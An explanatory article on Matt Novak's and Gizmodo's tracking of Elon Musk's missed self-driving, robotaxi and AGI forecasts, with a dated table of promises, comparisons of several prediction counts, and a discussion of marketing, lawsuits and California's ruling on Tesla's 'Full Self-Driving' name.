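# Matt Novak on Elon Musk's missed self-driving and robotaxi dates

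## Who is Matt Novak, and what has he written about Musk's promises?

Matt Novak is a US-based writer who writes about what people in earlier decades expected of the future and what happened instead. He started the blog Paleofuture in 2007 and later moved it to the technology site Gizmodo. Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has given dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013 and has missed most of them. In April 2024, Gizmodo published a slideshow of Musk's failed predictions, including robotaxis by 2020 and a car that could drive itself across the country. The slideshow fits Novak's usual subject, and he probably wrote it.

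Novak's blog Paleofuture began as part of a college writing course. It covers flying cars, jetpacks, meal pills, and old utopias and dystopias, and he draws much of it from his own collection of comic strips, press photos, toy rayguns and letters from futurists. When he brought the blog to Gizmodo in 2013, he wrote that past visions of the future give an honest view of what a generation hoped for and feared, and perhaps some insight into what comes next.

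Novak checks the stories people tell now against what people said at the time. In *Matt Novak takes us on a Paleofuture look into our hopes*, he told Paul Zenke that approval of the Apollo programme among American adults passed 51% only once, right after the first Moon landing. He thinks the memory of a whole country behind the programme comes from people who were children then. In a column for the magazine Pacific Standard, he explained how one can tell that there were no robot librarians in the 1950s.

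Novak is interested partly in the optimism itself. He told Zenke that every broadcast medium has gone through a wide-eyed stage, after which the technology disappoints and people keep the part that works. He is also wary of stories with a single hero, and in 2013 he gave a talk at the SXSW festival on Edison, Nikola Tesla and the myth of the lone inventor. A historian with these habits will want the exact wording and date of a new prediction, ask who besides the famous man is doing the work, and wait to see whether the prediction comes true.

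In *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo*, Novak promised his Smithsonian magazine readers that the blog would stay the same and that he would remain its only author. He stayed at Gizmodo for ten years, until the site laid him off in January 2023. In his farewell, Novak (2023) praised Gizmodo for letting its writers say bluntly what newspapers could not, such as that Musk was "an American oligarch making billions from government coffers". He added that nobody had ever called him unbiased, but he hoped readers would call him accurate. So he had formed his opinion of Musk well before the list appeared. Paleofuture continued at its own web address with roughly a post a week, according to the blog catalogue ooh.directory, and Novak was writing for Gizmodo again by July 2026.

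Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's paid driving software. The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 a human must supervise, at Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits, such as one part of a city, and at Level 5 it drives itself anywhere. Tesla sells FSD to car owners as "Supervised", a Level 2 system whose driver must watch the road. In unsupervised driving, no human is responsible for watching or taking over. Fortune (2025) described Tesla's planned unsupervised version as one that would let drivers stop paying attention to the road, even where the law still required them to sit behind the wheel. A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver, though Tesla also uses the word as the name of its ride service, whether or not a human is supervising. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*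 (2026) came out of a debate over whether FSD was still Level 2 or "effectively" Level 4, in which one reader proposed "Level 2++".

### The list of April 2024

A prediction about AI, rather than cars, prompted Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*. In a live audio talk on X, Musk had just told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human. He thought it would probably come "in the next year", then added "like within two years". He gave about five years for AI smarter than all humans working together with their computers.

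Gizmodo's introduction left open whether the AGI forecast was wrong, but said plenty of people thought Musk had misjudged how far away AGI was. One was the AI critic Gary Marcus, who offered to bet $1 million that AI would not be smarter than humans by the end of 2025. Marcus also pointed out that computers have been "smarter" than people in some sense for decades, so Musk needed to define his terms. Quartz reprinted the introduction soon afterwards.

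Each entry has a heading, a quotation from Musk, usually with its month and year, and a short account of what happened. Gizmodo's *Robotaxis by 2020* quotes Musk from April 2019, when he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year", with regulatory approval in at least one place. *Coast-to-Coast Autonomous Driving* starts with a January 2016 tweet in which Musk said that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York. It then cites his February 2018 estimate that a coast-to-coast drive was three months away, or six at most. The entry ends with "We're still waiting on that". It leaves out Musk's better-known promise, made in October 2016, of a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

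The list's format makes it easy to check, and some of its wording is loose. In the robotaxi entry, Gizmodo paraphrases Musk as comparing every other make of car to a horse because no rival would have Tesla's self-driving software, but in the quotation directly below, he is talking about hardware. The heading *Humans on Mars by 2024* is based on a June 2014 interview in which Musk was "hopeful" about a landing in 10 to 12 years, so it uses the early end of his range and drops the hedge. The late end has since passed too, with nobody on Mars. The predictions were still wrong, but the quotations are a more reliable record of the dates Musk gave than the headings are.

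The list also includes promises that weren't about cars. Gizmodo's *Hyperloop to O'Hare* describes the 18-mile tunnel that Musk's Boring Company planned to dig between downtown Chicago and the airport, for a ride of about 12 minutes in 16-passenger vehicles. The project never happened, and the entry quotes no deadline for it. The company's one working system, in Las Vegas, had human drivers taking ordinary Teslas slowly through a tunnel. The covid entry, Gizmodo's *Probably close to zero new cases…*, does have an exact deadline. On 19 March 2020, Musk expected almost no new American cases by the end of April, but at the end of April the country was recording about 20,000 a day.

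Gizmodo grants in its introduction that some of the failed predictions might still come true and that some of Musk's ideas have worked out, "mostly thanks to his brilliant team of people at SpaceX". That wording fits a distrust of lone inventors. In the Mars entry, Gizmodo calls SpaceX arguably the most impressive of his companies at delivering results. In the robotaxi entry, it notes that the rival services Cruise and Waymo had run into crashes and long shutdowns. Musk could even be the one to deliver robotaxis at scale, "but we'll believe it when we see it". The list's claim is therefore fairly narrow: Musk made these predictions, they had not come true by April 2024, and it is worth asking what went wrong and what motive he might have for the hype.

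The list cannot give a success rate, since its author picked only predictions that had failed.

### One list, several writers

Nobody seems to have updated the slideshow, since its robotaxi entry still describes an August 2024 unveiling as upcoming. Gizmodo's later articles add to the list, but it is not a maintained tracker. Jalopnik's *Keep Track Of Elon Musk's Broken Promises And Bad Predictions* recommends a website that is one, which counts the days since Musk said there would be a million robotaxis (1,598 at the time).

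It is safest to credit the April 2024 list to Gizmodo, and to credit Novak only with what he signed. The text of the list names no author and uses "we", in Gizmodo's house style. Setting a quotation beside its outcome is Novak's method, but other people at Gizmodo have used it too. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Tweets 'FREE AMERICA NOW'* checked the covid forecast in April 2020, just as it fell due. Gizmodo's *Humiliation Machine*, a list of ten broken promises, appeared in April 2023, three months after Novak had left, and should not be attributed to him. It overlaps with the 2024 list: the version at Gizmodo Australia (2023) follows the self-driving promises from 2020 on, including Musk's explanation that "feature complete" did not mean the features worked well.

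Novak returned to Musk's forecasts in two signed articles in the summer of 2026, neither of them about driving. *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?* (Novak, 2026), published on 27 July, discusses Musk's statement to the Economist that money would not matter in 2036. *Elon Musk* (Novak, 2026), published on 25 August, is about the humanoid robot Optimus. In it, Novak notes that in January 2025 Musk expected Tesla to have built about 10,000 of the robots by the end of that year, and he counts this among Musk's robot predictions that have already failed.

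Novak's colleagues wrote Gizmodo's robotaxi news in the same months. In July, Gil (2026) reported on a New Jersey bill that would require two types of sensor besides cameras, in *Elon Musk's Stubborn Insistence on Cameras Could Get Tesla's Robotaxis Banned*. In September, Gil (2026) covered the first paid rides in the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel or pedals, in *Tesla Rolls Out Cybercab Rides—and the Feds Roll Out an Investigation*. The same article covered the federal inquiry, opened that day, into how Tesla had certified the car. A few days later, Pearl (2026) wrote in *A Plane Almost Crashing Into a Bunch of Cybercabs Is a Reminder* that the cars were "piling up" unused.

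### From car dates to AI dates

Gizmodo returned to the AGI forecast in *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (December 2025), another article that does not name its writer. Citing Business Insider, Gizmodo reported that Musk now thought xAI, his AI company, could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026. It compared this with his reply in May 2024, when Logan Kilpatrick of Google asked how long until AGI and Musk answered "Next year". Gizmodo argued that Musk talks about AGI in whatever way suits his companies at the time, and allowed, with some sarcasm, that AGI might still arrive in the few weeks left of 2025.

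The slip was smaller than the headline made it look, because in April 2024 Musk had allowed up to two years, until April 2026. A larger slip came in July 2026, when, as Novak reports it, Musk told the Economist that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years, around 2031. The date had slipped by five years or more in a little over two years if he meant the smartest single human, or from about 2029 to 2031 if he meant all of humanity together. Under the first reading, Musk no longer thinks that his 2024 forecast came true.

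Musk made an earlier AI forecast in June 2017, when he replied to a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to match people at every task by about 2060. His own guess, which Fortune (2022) reprinted, was "2030 to 2040", because he thought progress was exponential. Year after year, he said self-driving cars were a year or two away, but his AI forecasts went from 13 to 23 years away to one or two, and then back to a date within his original range.

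Musk's record on self-driving cars is a reason to give his AI dates little weight. A forecast is evidence to the extent that the forecaster is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that other evidence puts the chance of AGI next year at 10%, and that Musk would predict it with 95% probability if it were coming and 90% if it were not. His prediction would then multiply the odds by 95/90, raising the chance from 10% to about 10.5%. Someone who says "next year" every year tells listeners almost nothing about next year, but he also gives them no reason to think AGI is further off than they did before he spoke. They have to judge when AGI will arrive from other evidence.

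Musk's AI forecasts may be a little more informative than that, since he once gave a distant date and later changed it to a nearer one. But he founded xAI in 2023, between the two forecasts, so by 2024 he had both new evidence about AI and a new company to promote. We can't tell from the forecasts alone how much each influenced the change.

The New York Times looked beyond the car dates and counted more than 600 of Musk's public predictions and commitments. The Daily Beast reports that he delivered fewer than one in five as promised. The share was nearly three-quarters for 2015 and less than half for 2020. FlowingData (2026) reports that the number he achieves each year has changed little over the past five years, while the number he announces has grown. This record gives good reason to expect Musk to miss the dates he sets. It is a poor guide to how late he will be, because it mixes product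 launches with much larger claims and some of the target dates have yet to arrive.

For Musk's robotaxi forecasts to come true, Tesla itself has to produce a robotaxi that has a regulator's permission and a very low rate of accidents on public roads. His AGI forecast of April 2024 was about AI in general, so any laboratory could have fulfilled it, and his habit of overpromising on his own products doesn't affect how fast the others work. The covid entry is in some ways the closer parallel, because there too Musk was forecasting something outside his companies' control. He justified that forecast by "current trends", much as he had justified his AI date in 2017 by exponential progress. But it is a single case, and AI systems have improved very quickly since 2024.

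In the July 2026 article, Novak calls the moneyless world that Musk expects to follow from AI absurd. He objects on political grounds that labour-saving machines do not change who gets what, and that programmes such as Medicare exist because governments created them. This argument would hold even if Musk were right about 2031. Novak's signed articles do not rely on Musk's record with cars to cast doubt on his predictions about AI.

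## Which dates did Musk set, and what had happened by then?

Musk missed nearly every date he set for self-driving between 2013 and 2024. He has met a few since 2025, mostly with a weaker product than he had described. As of December 2026, Tesla carries paying passengers with no employee in the car in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but its customers' cars still need a driver who watches the road.

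The table lists Musk's main promises with their hedges. Three of the promises are in Gizmodo's April 2024 list, and the rest come from other records of his talks, posts and investor calls.

| Date made | What Musk said | Deadline | State of things at the deadline | In Gizmodo's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York in "~2 years" | Early 2018 | No Tesla could do it | Yes |
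| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch"; a "goal" he felt "pretty good" about | End of 2017 | No drive | No |
| February 2018 | A coast-to-coast drive, "probably" in three months, six at the outside | August 2018 | No drive | Yes |
| April 2019 | Robotaxis "next year", with regulatory approval at least "somewhere" | End of 2020 | No robotaxis anywhere | Yes |
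| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis", "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | None | No |
| May 2019 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York with no human intervention | End of 2019 | No drive | No |
| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5; he "remain[ed] confident" | End of 2020 | Level 2 | No |
| January 2021 | A car more reliable than a human driver; "highly confident" | End of 2021 | Level 2 | No |
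| May 2023 | Full autonomy; "it does look like" it will happen this year | End of 2023 | Level 2 | No |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California; "we do expect" it | End of 2025 | Robotaxi rides in both states, with a Tesla employee in each car | No |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD as a paid service in Austin | June 2025 | Paid service opened on 22 June, with a Tesla employee in each car | No |
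| April 2025 | "Millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | About 1,300 robotaxis in early December | No |
| July 2025 | Ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S.", subject to regulators | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas | No |
| September 2025 | There "should be no safety driver" in the robotaxis | End of 2025 | First rides without one on 22 January 2026 | No |
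| January 2026 | Cybercab production starts in April | April 2026 | Started, slowly | No |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in "probably" a quarter to half of the country, and in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight cities in early December | No |

### The two driving entries in Gizmodo's list

The robotaxi entry holds up well. The quotation comes from Autonomy Day, Tesla's investor event of 22 April 2019, and Gizmodo keeps Musk's condition about regulatory approval. The lack of approval does not fully explain the delay. Hudson Labs (2026), an investor research platform that has published a list of Musk's Tesla predictions, points out that the software still needed a supervising driver in 2020, so Tesla had no driverless car for regulators to approve.

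Gizmodo quotes the milder of two claims Musk made that day and does not mention the million robotaxis. *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*, published the week after the event, gave the goal as a million self-driving Teslas on the road by 2020, which Tesla is still far from meeting. The claim Gizmodo quotes came true late, though how late depends on whether rides with a safety monitor in the car count. A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who watches a robotaxi and can intervene, from inside the car or from another vehicle. Tesla's first paid rides with a monitor in the car came four and a half years after the deadline, and its first without a monitor in the car came just over five years after the deadline.

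Condon (2025), in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, dates Musk's remark about a million robotaxis to January 2024, but he almost certainly made it at Autonomy Day.

The same entry quotes Musk as saying that only a Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving. This has turned out badly for people who bought a car because of it. The computer Tesla presented at Autonomy Day was Hardware 3. *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* (陈, 2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times count of his promises, reports that Musk conceded in April 2026 that cars with Hardware 3 cannot run the unsupervised software.

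The coast-to-coast entry is right about the outcome but mixes up two promises. The January 2016 tweet was about Summon, a feature that brings a parked Tesla to its owner. Musk expected any owner to be able to call an empty car across the country, with the car charging itself on the way. In October 2016 he promised something smaller, a single demonstration drive by Tesla from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square. In April 2017 he still expected that drive to happen in November or December of that year, and the "three months" he gave in February 2018 referred to the same drive.

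Gizmodo's entry omits the October pledge, so the February remark reads as if Musk had responded to the missing Summon feature by saying it was just around the corner. Both promises had failed by April 2024, so "still waiting" was fair. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* also conflates the two promises, applying the tweet's "~2 years" to the drive from Los Angeles to New York. It also reports that Musk said in 2019 that Tesla could have gamed the drive in 2018, and that customers' cars would make the trip later in 2019, which they did not.

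A Tesla has since driven itself across the country. Around the end of 2025, CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* reported that David Moss, a private owner, had travelled from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without taking over from Tesla's FSD software. By his account, his Model 3 covered 2,732.4 miles in two days and 20 hours, an average of about 40 miles an hour including stops.

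CleanTechnica says Moss's drive only "sort of" fulfilled the 2016 pledge, because Tesla did not make the drive itself and the car did not go to New York, where driving is harder. Moss also used the supervised version of FSD. Musk had promised that nobody would touch the charger, but owners still plug their Teslas in by hand. The drive falls even further short of the Summon promise, because that was for a car with nobody in it.

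The trip was part of a run of more than 10,000 miles in which Moss never intervened. That is impressive and would not have been possible in 2017, but it is little evidence of whether the car could do without him. American drivers go roughly 500,000 miles between police-reported crashes, about 50 times as far. Moss is also one of a great many owners, and people hear about the one with the longest run.

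### From "this year" to Austin

Between 2020 and 2023 Musk usually promised self-driving "this year", though people often remember him saying "next year". In April 2020 he said robotaxi functionality was "still looking good for this year", with regulatory approval "the big unknown". On an investor call later that month, he said he thought Tesla could have robotaxis in some markets in 2021. In July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would have the basics of Level 5 that year. In January 2021 he was confident that its cars would beat human reliability that year, and in April 2022 that cameras and neural networks would match or exceed human drivers by the end of the year. In May and July 2023 he again expected full autonomy by December.

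Anyone could check whether a robotaxi service existed, but only Tesla could have judged whether the "basic functionality" of Level 5 was complete in its test cars. Outsiders could check the product on sale, which was still a Level 2 system at the end of each of those years. One forecast partly came true. In August 2022, Musk hoped to have self-driving in wide release in the United States by the end of the year, and that November Tesla opened the FSD beta to every North American customer who had paid for it, though they still had to supervise it.

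In January 2025 Musk made a more specific promise, that Tesla would offer unsupervised driving as a paid service in Austin in June. Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars, as Condon reports, which carried invited passengers within a limited area for a flat $4.20. The launch met the promised month and city, but the driving was still supervised, with an employee in the passenger seat in case of trouble and others monitoring the cars remotely.

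He kept one other date that month. He had said a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June, and a Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles with nobody on board.

In July 2025, Musk thought Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the American population by the end of the year. At year's end, Tesla offered rides only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, where about 3% of Americans live, and every car carrying passengers also had a safety driver or monitor. Musk had made the goal subject to regulatory approval, which may explain why Tesla still uses safety drivers in California, but not why it kept monitors in its cars in Texas, which puts few restrictions on driverless cars.

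The monitors left the front seats on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline Musk had set in September. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) called these "actual robotaxi rides", and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the change applied to "a few" vehicles. The same day, Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* pointed to a video of two robotaxis in Austin, each with a black Tesla following close behind. Electrek was sure the monitors were now in the trailing cars. The video is good evidence that cars were following, but Electrek inferred who was in them and what they could have done in an emergency. If Electrek is right, Tesla had moved its supervision out of the car, and the first unsupervised rides came later than 22 January.

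Some sceptics' dates were wrong too. At the launch in 2025, the Morningstar analyst Seth Goldstein told Condon that he did not expect anyone in Austin to be able to download the app and take a robotaxi until 2028. Tesla was selling rides to the public there by September 2026.

### The service in December 2026

In January 2026, Tesla planned to add seven cities in the first half of the year. It added Dallas and Houston in April, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Including Austin, Tesla now runs cars without a monitor inside in eight cities. It would need to do so in dozens by 31 December to meet Musk's forecast.

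Tesla has come closer to meeting its dates for the Cybercab. Musk said in January that production would start in April, and it did, though by then he was telling investors to expect "very slow initial production", according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk 'injects some realism' into Q1 earnings call*. The car joined the Austin service on 3 September, and Jewiss (2026) counts this as on schedule in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*. It began carrying passengers in Dallas in November, and Tesla has announced a Miami launch for 10 December.

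The size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet depends on whether one counts registered cars or cars in service. Texas had 45 Cybercabs on its register of driverless vehicles on 3 September, 449 on 21 October and 1,224 on 4 December, along with 734 Model Ys. Registration allows Tesla to use a car but doesn't show that the car is in service. In late November, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders will have missed some cars, so the number in service was probably between those two figures.

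The gap was much wider in September. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, found eight cars active in the city over seven days, while Tesla had more than 400 registered in Texas. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports more than 1,300 vehicles across all cities in early December, citing the crowdsourced site Robotaxi Tracker.

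The mileage figures have a similar problem. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By October the total was over 3.3 million. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that the company did not say whether this included supervised miles. Including them could make a large difference, because in July Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 2.4 million paid miles, more than six times their unsupervised total.

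Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August. In one week of October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, and Musk declared victory. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as far as Tesla each week nationally.

Customers' own cars are furthest behind schedule. In July 2025, Musk expected owners in some places to have unsupervised FSD by the end of that year. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that in October 2026, Tesla gave the date as the "middle of next year". Musk had also said "confidently" that owners could add their cars to the robotaxi fleet during 2026, but Tesla has moved that to 2027 as well.

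One new deadline is weeks away. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company is "trying to get to customers by the end of this year" with the Cybercab, Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year'*. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that, as of late October, every Cybercab was going into Tesla's own fleet. Tesla could meet the deadline by delivering a handful of cars, but Dow doubts that buyers could use them before the unsupervised software arrives.

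### Three counts and a joke

The New York Times count of June 2026 is the largest. Feedbagel's *NYT Analysis* names its reporters as Kirsten Grind, Jack Ewing, Aaron Krolik and Lily Boyce. They went through more than 69,000 of Musk's social media posts from 2011 to January 2026, and 19 Tesla investor calls from 2021 onwards. They found 602 statements that set a future date, more than 60 of them about self-driving. They left out podcasts and press interviews.

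According to NDTV, Musk met 19% of the goals on time. Another 35% were met late or never, 33% could not be verified, and 13% were not yet due. Excluding the goals that were unverifiable or not yet due, he met about 35% on time. 陈 gives roughly 30% of all 602 goals, which does not fit the other accounts. Musk set only 13 goals in 2015 and 27 in 2020, so the fall in his success rate since 2015 is measured against small numbers in the early years.

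Of the three driving quotations in Gizmodo's list, only the Summon tweet clearly qualifies under the Times's rules. Musk made the Autonomy Day statement in a stage presentation and said "three months, six months at the outside" on an investor call in 2018, so neither would count unless he also posted it.

Hudson Labs covers only Tesla, with 151 predictions from February 2019 to May 2026, including some from interviews and stage events. It counts a product that arrives after its deadline as a miss. Of the first 47 predictions, which run to January 2022, 8 came true on time, 36 did not, and 3 were unresolved or not yet due. The 8 are 18% of those it could judge. The comparable Times figure is 35%, not 19%.

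Eleven of those 47 predictions were about autonomy or robotaxis, and only one came true. On 12 October 2020, Musk said a limited FSD beta would come out on 20 October, and it did.

Hudson Labs counts even narrow shortfalls as misses. Musk expected Tesla to deliver comfortably more than 500,000 cars in 2020, and it delivered 499,550. Hudson Labs also lists each new date for the same event separately, so Tesla's Battery Day, held in September 2020, accounts for three misses.

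Musk does worst in a volunteer-edited online list that covers only his driving forecasts. It has 37 forecasts, made from September 2013 to January 2026. By December 2026, 28 had failed, 4 had partly come true, 3 were still open, and 2 had come true as stated: the factory delivery of June 2025 and the start of Cybercab production. None of the 25 made before October 2024 came true in full. The dates Musk kept were at most a few months away and concerned something Tesla was already preparing to release. A short deadline was not enough by itself, since he also missed the one for the coast-to-coast drive of 2018.

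MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), a satirical site, tracks 94 forecasts across all of Musk's companies. It rates his accuracy at 24%, with half credit for predictions that came true late. Only 8 of the 73 predictions scored (11%) came true on time. Gizmodo's robotaxi entry would count as a miss under Hudson Labs' scoring and as half a success under MuskOmeter's.

Repeated promises are harder to score. Musk forecast full autonomy in one form or another nearly every year, which could be counted as one renewed promise or as several. Counting each forecast separately makes more sense for judging how far to trust his next date, because people who bought FSD in 2021 heard a different forecast from those who bought it in 2023. However, it exaggerates how many different things Tesla failed to build.

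## Do the promises work as marketing?

Novak raises this question but does not answer it. In the introduction to the April 2024 list, which he probably wrote, Gizmodo invites readers to ask what motive Musk might have for "hyping up technologies long before they're ready". Gizmodo says his AGI forecasts make for "cool-sounding headlines", but also that he "earnestly seems to believe" them. It does not accuse him there of naming dates to sell cars or shares, and Novak does not seem to have made that argument in a signed article, though other critics have.

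They argue that if Teslas will soon drive themselves, it makes sense to buy the software now, before it works, and to pay more for Tesla's shares than a carmaker's profits would justify. In their view, missing a date does Musk little harm because he gives a new one. Sherwood News' *Elon Musk’s timelines are meaningless* (2024) compares his 2019 forecast with an earnings call five years later, on which he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla could not do it "next year". DSHR's Blog (2024), a technology blog, estimates that about 70% of Tesla's share price comes from Musk hyping the technology, which would make promoting the shares more than twice as important to him as selling cars.

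This argument combines two claims: that the promises help Tesla sell software and shares, and that Musk makes them for that reason. There is good evidence that the prospect of self-driving helps Tesla sell both. The evidence that his dates further increase those sales is weaker, and no ruling so far has settled why he gives them.

### Selling software before it worked

Tesla began selling FSD in October 2016, the same month Musk promised the coast-to-coast drive. Thomas LoSavio, who bought a Model S in early 2017, paid $3,000 for FSD on top of $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of driver-assistance features. At the time, FSD added nothing to what Enhanced Autopilot could do. Tesla raised the price in steps to $15,000 in 2022, then cut it to $12,000 in 2023 and $8,000 in 2024. In February 2026 it ended one-time purchases and offered FSD only as a $99-a-month subscription, according to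 Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

Musk gave customers reasons not to wait. In 2020 he wrote that the price of the self-driving option would keep rising as the software got closer to full self-driving. At Autonomy Day, Tesla estimated that a car could earn its owner about $30,000 a year as a robotaxi. At that rate, an option costing a few thousand dollars is a bargain if the car starts earning next year, but close to worthless if the car is scrapped before the software is ready.

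LoSavio says the dates influenced him. He read that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country and assumed he would have the software in a year or two. He became the lead plaintiff in a suit by FSD buyers in the Northern District of California, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). In that case, Judge Rita Lin examined how Tesla reaches its customers. Tesla does not buy television or magazine advertising. It relies on its website, supported by press conferences, online videos and Musk's Twitter account.

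Lin nevertheless found no proof that most buyers had seen the coast-to-coast promise. By her count, Musk made it only four times. His 2019 tweet about it drew about 2,300 engagements, such as likes and replies, and his 2017 tweet about 300. She saw no evidence that the promise ever appeared on Tesla's website. She reached the opposite conclusion about the claim that every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving. That claim had no date in it and stayed on the site from October 2016 to August 2024.

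Engagements are a poor measure of reach, since most people who read a tweet don't respond to it and newspapers repeat what Musk says. Lin also wasn't asking about his robotaxi forecasts, which got far more attention. Her finding means that the buyers' lawyers had not measured how many people the promise reached, and it may have reached many.

Lin allowed thousands of Californian buyers to sue together over the hardware claim, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out her order on 16 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges thought too many questions depended on what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. Later in October, a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88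 owners. Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol* that the court held the FSD package had never promised driving without human involvement.

FSD has sold only moderately well. When Musk admitted that Tesla would have to replace the older computers in the cars of customers who had paid for FSD, he said he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought" it. Tesla has since told investors that it has 1.1 million FSD subscribers, about one for every eight cars it had delivered by the end of 2025. If all of them paid $99 a month, Tesla would take in about $1.3 billion a year, compared with total revenue of about $95 billion in 2025. If the promises are worth a lot to Tesla, most of that value must come through the share price.

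### The share price

On 2 May 2019, ten days after Autonomy Day, Tesla announced a sale of new shares and convertible notes, which raised about $2.7 billion. On a call with investors that day, Musk reportedly said that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company. The company was then worth a little over $40 billion.

This is the best case for the marketing argument, because Musk was using autonomy to raise money within days of his robotaxi forecast. But Tesla also had an ordinary reason to need cash, since it had just reported a quarterly loss of $702 million. Investors paid $243 for each new share, about 11% less than the price just before Autonomy Day. Musk's forecast may have kept the price from falling further, but we can't know what the price would have been without it.

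Tesla's shares have not consistently risen around big announcements. They fell 3.9% on Autonomy Day and more than 7% after the Cybercab event of October 2024, then rose about 4% in January 2026, when Musk announced rides without a monitor in the car. Tesla's shares often move 3% or 4% on an ordinary day, so only the October 2024 fall clearly stands out. These moves therefore don't establish that investors ignore promises and reward delivery.

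Even that fall is hard to interpret, because a one-day move reflects how the news compares with what investors expected. Fortune (2024) reported that the shares had been rising before the Cybercab event, and that Musk then offered "big promises but few details". In a note quoted by Futurism, analysts at the bank Piper Sandler thought the shares might drop as "pre-event momentum fizzles". The event may therefore have disappointed investors whose hopes Musk had raised earlier. If so, his promises had already pushed up the price.

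Unrelated news also moves Tesla's shares, which fell even on the day the company won its appeal against the FSD buyers (Ehsan, 2026, *Tesla Just Won in Court*). A better test would adjust Tesla's share price changes for the wider market, then compare the days of all Musk's dated forecasts with ordinary days. It would still miss any effect that built up slowly.

Ehsan puts Tesla's total value at about a trillion dollars, more than 20 times what it was at Autonomy Day, although Tesla delivered fewer cars in 2025 than in 2023. Shareholders are clearly paying for something other than current car sales. According to Fortune (2025), Farzad Mesbahi, a former Tesla employee who follows the company closely, told a podcast that driverless cars had been part of the case for investing "for a really, really long time".

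But an investor who doesn't believe Musk's dates might still pay a high price for the stock today because they expect Tesla to run a huge robotaxi business in the 2030s. The 70% estimate attributes all of that expectation to hype.

The rise in value supports the claim that missed dates did little to hurt Musk with investors. He missed one nearly every year, and they still bid the shares up. But Tesla also grew from about 245,000 deliveries in 2018 to about 1.6 million in 2025, and that growth could have hidden any damage the missed dates did to the share price.

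### California's ruling on the names

In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the case concerned written marketing from May 2021 onwards, mostly on Tesla's website. One sentence described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published that sentence, and the DMV found that they still could not.

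The administrative judge who heard the case thought a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a driver's constant attention. The judge called this belief "wrong—both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", according to Daily Dot, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV softened this, giving Tesla 60 days to change its marketing before any suspension of its dealer licence.

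Tesla had already renamed its software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It now also dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend the company. Tesla sued the DMV the same month to overturn the finding, arguing that the agency had never proved that consumers were confused. Electrek points out that in a poll Tesla had commissioned for the case, about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

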